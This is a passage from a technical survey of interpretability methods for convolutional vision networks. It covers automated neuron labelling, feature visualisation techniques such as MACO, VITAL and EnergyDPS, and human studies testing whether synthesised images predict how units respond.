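The method worked better in deeper layers, but its texture labels were still weak even in Conv5, although people's own descriptions of texture channels there were nearly always accepted. Some disagreements were about interpretation. For instance, people described one Conv4 channel as detecting windows, while the best match in Broden was "chequered".

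The human ratings are also limited because they cover only the top patches. Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture of Conv5 channels whose top patches consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best single channel did. When they replaced all 256 channels with random mixtures that preserved the layer's information, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. This is good evidence that single channels match Broden's concepts better than arbitrary directions do, though a carefully chosen direction might match them even better.

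*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a later version that uses a separate network to mark the concepts, so people don't have to outline them in every test image. This version raises the share of activations in the mask to 1%. The later study also tested what channels contributed by switching them off. Removing a "snow" channel reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%.

### Descriptions in words

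A label from a fixed list cannot express "grass, but only near animals", which is how one channel in a scene network behaves. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) uses this example to introduce MILAN, a method that writes phrases instead of choosing labels. Its training data came from people who described what the top 15 images had in common for each of about 20,000 channels and other units, with three people per unit. A captioning model learned from these descriptions how likely a person would be to use a phrase *d* for a set of highlighted image regions *E*. A second model learned how common each phrase is overall. MILAN then searches for the phrase with the highest value of

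log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose "similar colour patterns" has a probability of 0.10 both for these images and overall, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.05 for these images and 0.0001 overall. With natural logarithms, the first phrase scores −1.84 and the second −1.15, so MILAN chooses "grass near animals" even though a person would be less likely to write it for these images.

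MILAN's phrases matched human descriptions more closely than Network Dissection's labels did. On four networks left out of training, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity in meaning, while Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. But MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes, missed the cupcakes in a channel that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and sometimes gave a vague phrase instead of a specific one. The human descriptions were also based on the same few top images, so the score would not drop if those images misled both MILAN and the people describing them.

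*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels channels without human descriptions by using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, describes the steps. CLIP scores every test image against every entry in a list of words, and the network under study gives the channel's activation for each image. The method labels the channel with the word whose scores best match its activations, giving most weight to the images that activate it most strongly. The list is easy to change, but the label must come from it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) proposes Describe-and-Dissect, which avoids the list by captioning strongly activating crops and having a language model summarise the captions.

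All these methods describe images that someone has already collected. MAIA, an agent built on a language model, can also run experiments. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), it can look at top images, generate new images and edit existing ones to see how the unit's response changes. For the clock problem, it could remove the clock's curved rim and leave the hands. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version that makes a few changes at a time and must settle on a description after 25 rounds.

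*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A language model starts with ten ImageNet categories and their scores for the channel, then proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the channel's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the best three concepts. For one channel, "pool table" and "dumbbell" led to "weightlifting". On average, the loop produced a better label than any in its starting vocabulary for a quarter of the channels.

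Other recent methods also use images that barely activate the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs each top image with a similar one that produces a weak response, then asks a vision-language model what appears only in the top images. If clocks with square frames did not excite 3b:379, this comparison could suggest that the unit responds to the round rim.

### How to score a description

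Asking people whether a description fits a unit's top images cannot reveal that the description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains this using six test images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets.

| Description | Share of activating images it fits (recall) | Share of images it fits that activate the unit (precision) | IoU |
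|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, judging a description by only the unit's top images measures recall, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". Generating pictures of the described concept has the opposite bias. The description "dog" scores well because pictures of dogs all activate the unit, and cats are never tested. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a correct concept's labels or randomly adding enough to double them. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Only five did, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept.

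This affects how much weight to give the results for *LINE*. When Zaigrajew and colleagues generated pictures from each method's labels, the pictures for *LINE* activated the channel more than control images about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect and 76% for Describe-and-Dissect. This measure favours narrow labels, and changing the image generator in *LINE* lowered its score. The group therefore also measured the correlation between activation and how well each real image matched the label. *LINE* again came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. This is low even allowing for errors in the automatic matching, so a label can identify images that activate a channel while predicting very little about its response to other images.

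Zaigrajew and colleagues blame the poor results of Describe-and-Dissect on its crops, which often leave the captioning model with an unrecognisable fragment. This is a reason to be careful about cropping more tightly than the receptive field, since the crop may remove context that affected the unit. Their own method has trouble with polysemantic units, because it may focus on one kind of image and miss the others. It also depends on the image generator being able to draw the concept, which is doubtful for medical scans.

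Captions can omit visual information that a language model needs to describe a feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model receives captions of image patches with their activations, writes a description of the feature, and tests the description by using it to predict activations. The captions for one feature included a "lush and vibrant" grassy field with an activation of 5 and a cloudy blue sky with an activation of 6. If the feature responds to stripes or speckles of a certain size, captions like these are unlikely to mention them.

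Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much a written description leaves out. They gave a model pairs of similar photographs and asked which one activated a feature more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. For bird photographs and features of one vision transformer, the model was right 62.8% of the time with a text description and 66.3% with the images that activated the feature most strongly. Adding images with low activations raised this to 73.0%. The three methods ranked in the same order on all four image collections they tested, though these were sparse autoencoder features, not single channels of a convolutional network.

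## Synthesising an image that activates a unit

The photographs that activate a unit most can mislead because they include things that merely accompany what the unit detects, as clocks did for the curve channel 3b:379. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, makes a new image instead. An optimiser starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise the unit's activation, so the image need not contain a clock if a curve alone works as well. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this as a reason to optimise an image even when a large dataset is available. But the optimiser can also produce images unlike anything in the training data, and much of the research on the method has gone into preventing this.

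### Gradient ascent

The optimiser looks for the image *x* with the largest value of

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. The search has five steps:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read the unit's activation.
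3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives the change in activation per small increase in each pixel. Subtract λ times the gradient of the penalty.
4. Multiply the result by a step size and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

It is safer to read the activation before the ReLU. If the starting noise puts the unit below zero, its value after the ReLU is 0 and small changes to the pixels don't change it, so the gradient is zero and the search never starts.

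For example, a unit with two input pixels, weights 3 and 4, and a bias of −2 has an activation of 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 2. Its gradient is (3, 4) for every image. Brighter pixels always raise the activation, so it has no maximum unless the image is constrained. Here the image must have length 1, meaning that *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1. The search starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 1. A step of 0.25 along the gradient leads to (1.75, 1), and rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.87, 0.50), with an activation of about 2.59. The next two steps raise the activation to 2.92 and 2.98. The maximum is 3, at (0.6, 0.8), where the image is a scaled copy of the weights.

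The fixed length can be replaced by a penalty, λ(*x*₁² + *x*₂²), subtracted from the unit's activation. The best image is then (3, 4) divided by 2λ. With λ = 2.5 this is again (0.6, 0.8), and with λ = 1 it is the same pattern with 2.5 times the contrast. The contrast of a synthesised image may therefore depend more on the penalty than on the unit.

In a deep network, the gradient changes at each step because changing the image changes which ReLUs are active and which entries are largest in each pooling window. The unit's activation may have many peaks, and the starting noise helps determine which one the search reaches. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows the image at three points in such a search in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The target was an autoencoder feature associated with golf balls. Circular shapes emerged from the noise first, and the balls' dimpled texture was clear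 by the end.

### Why the result is often noise

Without a penalty, the search usually produces fine, meaningless noise to which the network responds strongly. This is possible partly because small changes add up across many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each has a weight of 0.01 and changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about 15, even though a one per cent change in brightness is hard to see.

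Olah and colleagues attribute the fine grain partly to pooling and to filters that move more than one entry at a time. Suppose a filter three entries wide moves two entries at a time, so its windows cover entries 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Entries 3 and 5 each lie in two windows, but entry 4 lies in only one. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at every other entry, and each step adds more of this pattern to the image. In two dimensions, the pattern is a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the noise. It also resembles adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

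### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to penalise the pixels. A penalty on their size limits contrast but treats grain and smooth shading alike, so researchers often add a penalty on total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, a very strong variation penalty would move the image from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the activation by only about 0.05. But if the weights were 3 and −4, the unit would detect an edge. Its best image would be (0.6, −0.8), with an activation of 3, whereas the better of the two uniform images would give −1.29. The penalty would remove that edge. Blurring the image after every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves sharp boundaries, reduces the problem slightly.

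Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the search favours patterns that survive small changes. If stripes repeat every two pixels, a shift of one pixel swaps the bright and dark bars, and the contributions from different steps tend to cancel. If they repeat every twenty pixels, the same shift moves them by only a twentieth of a cycle. Larger shifts can be a problem when the target is a single unit that responds to only one phase. Shifts of up to 16 pixels in either direction move any stripes that repeat within 32 pixels through every phase, so the search may lose the pattern that activates the unit. Studies of phase should use much smaller shifts.

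The optimiser can also adjust waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves, each with a coefficient that sets its phase and contrast. Broad waves carry most of the contrast in photographs, so Olah and colleagues multiply each coefficient by a fixed scale that is larger for broad waves. Suppose the scale is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, and that extra contrast in either would raise the activation equally. The broad wave's coefficient then has ten times the gradient, and the scale multiplies its change by ten again, so the broad wave's contrast grows 100 times as fast as the fine one's. Adam, the optimiser they used, evens out the steps across coefficients, which would reduce the advantage to about tenfold.

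This rescaling, called preconditioning, doesn't move the peaks of the objective but changes how quickly the search approaches each one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it also acts as a penalty. Their images kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, which suggests that the search was just slow. But preconditioning seemed to reduce the noise even with every other remedy switched off. They also removed the correlations between red, green and blue typical of photographs, so the optimiser could change each colour component independently.

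The strongest constraint is a learned image prior, a second network trained to produce or recognise realistic images. The optimiser can, for example, adjust the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. The resulting pictures can look like photographs, but it may be impossible to tell which parts are due to the unit and which to the generator. If the unit responds to a bare curve, a generator trained mostly on clocks could turn that curve into a clock face.

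### What to maximise

Olah and colleagues list five objectives, each of which leaves the investigator with a different decision.

| Objective | What the optimiser raises | What the investigator must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel at one position | Which position to use and how much image to place around it |
| Channel | One channel at all positions | How to combine the positions, for instance by their mean or maximum |
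| Layer, or "DeepDream" | The squares of all activations in a layer | Which image to start from |
| Class logit | A class score before the final normalisation | Whether to accept evidence for the class that also supports other classes |
| Class probability | The score after normalisation | Whether to accept a rise that comes only from suppressing other classes |

"Neuron" here means a single unit. Pixels outside its receptive field have no gradient and remain noise, so the image needs to be only slightly larger than the receptive field, with room for any random shifts. Choosing a unit near the centre of the channel keeps its receptive field away from the edges of the image. The channel objective doesn't require choosing a position, and Olah and colleagues used it for most of their pictures, but the repeated patterns it produces don't show whether any one unit tolerates a shift.

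Squaring makes the layer objective depend heavily on the starting image. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so a channel with an activation of 10 has ten times as much influence as one with an activation of 1. The search exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to, which is useful for exploring a photograph but of little use for studying any particular channel.

Maximising a class's probability differs from maximising its logit because the normalisation, called softmax, makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes. If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the cat logit to −2 raises the probability of "dog" to 0.98 without adding evidence of a dog. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the logit, though they thought softmax might also be harder to optimise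 through.

The objective can also combine channels. Adding a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. Another variant produces several images at once and rewards differences between them.

### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

Preconditioning worked on VGG but not on deeper networks, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. In a vision transformer, the synthesised images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. Their method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet. The optimiser can change only the phases φ, and the image is

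*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* e^(*i*φ))

where *r* is the fixed set of magnitudes and *F*⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues chose phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Waves can still form shapes when only their positions change. Two waves with a contrast of 1 add up to 2 where their bright bars coincide, and cancel where a bright bar meets a dark one. An edge appears where many waves line up.

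The magnitudes also fix the overall contrast, so MACO needs no penalty and no λ. At each step, it adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, crops the image at random to about 25% of its size on average, and enlarges the crop to the network's input size. It also averages the pixel gradients over the search to make a transparency map, which hides areas that had little influence.

The constraint is a disadvantage for some units. A field of even stripes has nearly all its energy at one frequency, so an image with the average magnitudes of photographs cannot be filled with such stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

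MACO was tested on 500 class logits in each of three networks, of which only ResNetV2 was convolutional. On ResNetV2, MACO's images were closer than those from preconditioning to real photographs of their classes, with a distance in the network's intermediate layers of 1,248 against 1,837. On a second measure, which compares whole sets of images, the two methods scored almost the same (313 against 318). Six other networks classified MACO's ResNetV2 images with accuracies of 82% to 97%, compared with 20% to 64% for images from preconditioning.

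When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency map, the cropping and the noise in turn, the average logit rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less similar to photographs. They ran this test only on a transformer, so the size of the trade-off between activation and naturalness in convolutional networks is unknown.

They also asked 174 people which of two partly covered photographs would more strongly activate a class unit in VGG16, ResNet-50 or a transformer. Seeing MACO images instead of preconditioned ones multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 with the transparency map and 1.9 without it. These estimates pool all three networks, and every unit was in the output layer, so they are weak evidence about channels in the middle of a convolutional network.

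Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO with another objective. For each photograph, they maximised the summed activations of the six units that contributed most to the predicted class. To check whether the synthesised images preserved what had led to the predictions, they measured top-1 accuracy on them. It was 92% for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and 79% for a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of units lowered accuracy for all three of these convolutional networks, but raised it from 11% to 99% for one transformer.

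### VITAL: matching real activations

Maximising a unit's activation tends to produce an image that repeats the patterns that activate it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead adjusts the image until its activations have the same distribution as those from real reference images. For a class, the reference images are 50 of its training photographs, chosen at random. For an internal channel, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, with no more than one from each photograph.

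The comparison sorts the activations in each channel. Suppose a channel has three positions, and two reference images give it the values (2, 4, 3) and (0, 6, 3). Sorting each set from low to high and averaging the two gives (1, 3, 5). If the image under construction gives (5, 1, 9), its lowest value should be 1, its middle value 3 and its highest 5, so the targets are (3, 1, 5). The loss is the average squared difference, (4 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 6.7. The optimiser lowers the total loss across several layers, along with small penalties on the size and variation of pixel values.

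This loss discourages tiling an image with copies of an eye, because the copies would produce more high values in the eye channel than the references do. If the references are all striped surfaces, they also produce many high values, so the repetition can remain. Sorting discards position, so the method can scramble an object's parts. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in a generated image of a Persian cat and difficulty with complex scenes.

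For internal channels, matching activations alone would also reproduce the background of the reference patches, such as grass behind an animal's ear. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target, using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides a response among the earlier units that produced it. The result depends on how accurate that division is. The target's activation influences the image only through the choice of patches and the relevance scores, because it is not part of the loss. If the top patches are misleading, the image will reproduce the error in a more convincing form.

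Görgün and colleagues tested class images from three convolutional networks and two transformers. In one test, CLIP classified the images. The table gives its accuracy for the convolutional networks.

| Network | VITAL | MACO | Preconditioning | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 63.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 58.7% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 70.6% |

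VITAL's images are clearly easier to recognise, but its references are photographs of the class. Some of what CLIP recognises may therefore come from those photographs rather than from anything the network relies on.

The test of internal channels compared synthesised images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 channels in a ResNet-50. A score of 0.5 would mean that a synthesised image activates the channel more strongly than one of these photographs half the time. VITAL scored 0.56, preconditioning 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The low scores of preconditioning and MACO are odd, because both methods are designed to maximise activation. Cropping may partly explain them, because a pattern that activates the channel in an enlarged crop is much smaller when the network receives the whole image.

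Participants in a 58-person study rated VITAL's images of internal channels as closer to the reference patches than MACO's. But they had little confidence in VITAL's images of intermediate ResNet-50 channels, so the progress on images of classes has carried over only partly to the units that investigators most need to identify.

### EnergyDPS: sampling many images

An optimiser reports a peak, and a peak may be a very unusual image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose drawing samples from a distribution of natural images tilted towards high activation:

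*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is how common an image is among natural images, *s*(*x*) is its activation score, and β sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose 90% of images are plain and score 0, while 10% are striped and score 2. With β = 1, the striped images have a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the plain ones, so they make up 45% of the samples. With β = 2, they make up 86%. An optimiser would return a striped image every time. Of all distributions with the same average score, the tilted distribution is closest to *p* in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

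Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each stage, the method predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of its activation score, and shifts the unfinished image in that direction. Exact sampling would need a different correction at every noise level, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently for thousands of features. The diffusion model is also a learned prior, so it can be unclear whether a detail in the image comes from the unit or from the prior. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

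Zhou and colleagues tested a convolutional version of DINOv3, a network trained without labels, mostly using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. The score for each feature was 0.3 times its highest activation plus 0.7 times its average positive activation over a 16 × 16 grid. An activation of 16 therefore scores about 4.8 if it occurs at a single position and 16 if it occurs at every position. They found that this mixture produced less repetitive texture than the maximum alone. The score still favours patterns that fill the image, so it is a poor choice for deciding whether a feature responds to an isolated element or a texture.

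For each of 100 features, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly a set of four images showed a shared concept. Their ratings average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for a method labelled MACO, and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of an image generator. The raters differed widely. One gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77. The comparison with MACO is also doubtful, because Zhou and colleagues describe their version as optimising pixels directly, which the published method does not do.

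Zhou and colleagues also tried EnergyDPS on 100 individual neurons. A language model gave these images an average score of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for autoencoder features, and only 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5. They take this as a sign that single neurons are polysemantic. That is plausible, but four different-looking images could also come from a unit that responds to one texture on many kinds of object.

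The strength of the tilt can change what a feature appears to represent. For one feature, samples at low activations showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court. Samples at high activations showed a tennis ball, often without the court, so an investigator who saw only the strongest image could miss the court.

### Settings to record

Published results for MACO differ considerably. Other networks recognised most of the images Fel and colleagues made from ResNetV2. Görgün and colleagues reported that ResNet-50 correctly classified only 29% of the MACO images made from that network at 224 × 224 pixels, and 2% at 1,024 × 1,024. The studies used different networks, image sizes and scoring procedures, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

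The main published settings are as follows.

| | Olah and colleagues | MACO | VITAL | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Scaled Fourier coefficients | Fourier phases | Pixels | A partly denoised image |
| Optimiser or sampler | Adam, step size 0.05, 2,560 steps | NAdam, step size 1.0, 256 steps | Adam, step size 1.0 | Diffusion sampler, guidance rate 0.1 |
| Random changes | Shifts, scaling and rotation | Crops and pixel noise | Shifts | New noise at each stage |
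| What comes from photographs | Colour correlations | Average magnitudes | 50 reference images or patches | A trained diffusion model |

The order and range of the random changes matter too. At every step, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. They then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

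Someone trying to reproduce an image also needs:

- the exact version of the network and its weights, and how the program scales pixel values before the first layer
- the layer, channel and position, whether the activation comes from before or after the ReLU, and how the objective combines positions
- the image size, starting image and random seed, and the number of runs from which the investigator chose the picture
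- the weight of every penalty, and the reference images or image prior
- any cropping, contrast adjustment or transparency applied afterwards.

The investigator should record the finished image's activation, measured without random changes, alongside the activations of the starting noise and the top photographs. If the synthesised image activates the unit less than the photographs do, the search may have stopped too early or the constraints may have been too strong. The investigator should adjust the search or the constraints before interpreting the image.

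## How well synthesised images predict a unit's behaviour

Investigators should treat a synthesised image as a hypothesis. If the image for a channel is full of black and yellow patches, photographs with such patches should activate the channel more than other photographs do, and covering the patches should lower its response. Researchers have tested both kinds of prediction by showing people the images and asking them to guess how the network responds.

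### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on channels in the middle of a network, InceptionV1. In a typical trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs activated the channel more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. Guessing between the two would be right half the time. The eighteen reference images were either photographs or images synthesised by Olah and colleagues' method, which raised the channel's average activation over all positions.

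Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly in 82% (±4 percentage points) of trials with synthetic images and 92% (±2) with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Using channels with clear visualisations, most of them chosen by Olah and colleagues, made little difference.

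A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. Participants who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as is common in papers that present a channel, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

Synthetic images therefore carry information about a channel. The advantage of photographs is harder to interpret, because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection. If most of the photographs that strongly activate a curve channel show clocks, a participant can pick the test photograph with a clock without noticing the curve. Optimisation is supposed to remove such coincidences, so photographs may score higher on this task because of a flaw. But the coincidence is useful to anyone who only wants to predict how the network will respond to more photographs.

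The 82% is also closer to a ceiling than to a typical score, because Borowski and colleagues chose test photographs from the extremes to give participants the best possible chance.

### Covering part of a photograph

A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so photographs alone may not reveal whether a channel responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. If a synthetic image isolates the cause, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the channel's response changes when a square covers the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on channels from nine layers of InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

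They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and moved a plain square, 90 pixels wide, across it. The square covers about 16% of an image 224 pixels wide. They kept the copy in which the channel's response stayed highest and the one in which it fell lowest, and participants had to pick the copy with the higher response. Chance was again 50%. The experiments involved 323 online workers. The main comparison had 50 in each of five groups, which saw different reference images:

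- synthetic images
- photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch
- no reference images.

Participants who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference images. The other three groups scored 66% to 67%, and only the group without reference images differed significantly from the rest. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible, which requires no knowledge of the channel, scored 63%.

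Some of the difficulty came from the task. The square had a fixed size, so it could hide too much or too little, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference between the two copies' responses. If a channel responds to a texture that fills the photograph, a square will lower its average response by a similar amount wherever it is placed, and no reference image could help much. But all five groups saw the same pairs of photographs, and synthetic images gave no measurable advantage over photographs on the kind of question where they should have had one.

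Fel and colleagues' later comparison of MACO with preconditioning suggests that better synthetic images can help people, but it cannot show that images from either method are more useful than photographs.

### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks to test whether those newer than InceptionV1 are easier to understand. The smallest, InceptionV1, has 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The team drew 84 channels or other units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each one. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

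With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, whatever the network. They did no better on networks with more weights or more training images, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on InceptionV1. Synthetic images were less useful than photographs in every network where the team tested them. The team left transformers out of that comparison because there was no accepted way to synthesise images for them.

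Synthetic images were much more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far better. The low scores for synthetic images from newer networks may be partly due to the synthesis method, which researchers had refined mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted only the number of steps and the diversity setting for each network.

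They then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by choosing less extreme test photographs while keeping the same reference images. In the mildest test, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so only one photograph in a hundred activated the channel more. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with reference photographs also dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

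This is the most damaging of the human results, because nearly all the photographs a network processes produce responses below that level. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which gives no sign that a channel has two separate modes of behaviour. The result therefore can't easily be excused by saying that the reference images illustrate only the stronger mode. Like Gu and colleagues' results, the failure of the top photographs is a reason to sample from the whole range of activations.

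In a small test using the same data, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no reliable relationship between how spread out a channel's activation is across the image and how well people did on that channel. They had expected people to do better when the activation forms one localised peak. However, spread-out activation is only a rough sign that a channel is selective for texture, and the task never required anyone to say whether a channel needed the whole pattern or one element of it.

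### Tests without human raters

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 channels in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the raters with an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. A workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describes a further check in which people judged units chosen to test the score's predictions. According to the charts published with it, the score also reproduces the human ranking of the nine networks. The score makes it practical to find the channels that people would understand best or worst, but it inherits the limits of the human task, including the reliance on extreme images.

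Other recent measures assess how images look to people rather than how well they help people predict a unit's behaviour. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic scores for polysemanticity and for "clarity", meaning how easily someone can see a common theme in a unit's example images, and compares them with people's judgements. A clear theme may not be what the unit responds to, as when nine example images all show clocks but the channel responds to curves. Görgün and colleagues collected ratings of VITAL's images of internal channels, but these also measured resemblance, and a good rating does not establish that the images would help anyone predict a response.

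*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses a task closer to prediction to test features that sparse autoencoders found in large vision networks. Participants see a synthesised image of a feature, the images that activate it most, and heatmaps of where it is active. In one condition they click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image, and in another they describe the feature in words. Clicking on a location demands more than choosing between two photographs, because someone who has mistaken the background for the feature will click in the wrong place. But participants see all three aids together, so we cannot attribute their accuracy to the synthesised image alone.

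A stronger response does not make an image a better guide to a unit's behaviour either. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for a model that predicts human brain activity. Their images for a face-selective brain area produced a predicted response about four times as large as a photograph of a face did. They interpret these images as adversarial "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples of what the area responds to. The synthesised images were still informative, since they became larger in scale and more complex across successive visual areas, as physiologists would expect.

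### Comparing activations layer by layer

People might fail these tests because they cannot interpret the images, even if the images are accurate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes synthetic images and photographs, without relying on human judgements.

They studied class scores because the training labels fix what each one should respond to. If an image synthesised for "cat" contains the features by which the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats on its way through the network. Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each. At every layer, they ranked the activations produced by each image and correlated the rankings for pairs of images. They then rescaled the average correlation *s* between synthetic images and photographs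 of the same class as

(*s* − *s*_different) / (*s*_same − *s*_different)

where *s*_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class and *s*_different the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.40 with one another and 0.20 with photographs of other things. A synthetic cat with a correlation of 0.22 with photographs of cats would score 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that it resembled them as closely as another photograph of a cat does.

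The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in fine detail, which would lower its scores in the earliest layers. They do not think this accounts for the low scores in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects.

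To check whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, they repeated the photograph comparisons with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for networks to classify, while NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. In both, photographs of the same class were still more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of photographs is therefore not enough to explain the gap, though synthetic images may be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

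The layout of the images might explain some of the gap. The comparison treats every position in a layer separately, so the largest layer supplies 802,816 values per image. A synthetic image with cats' faces all over it could activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout. The experiment also covered only class scores in one network. A visualisation of a curve channel in mixed3b has far fewer layers to pass through and may score higher or lower.

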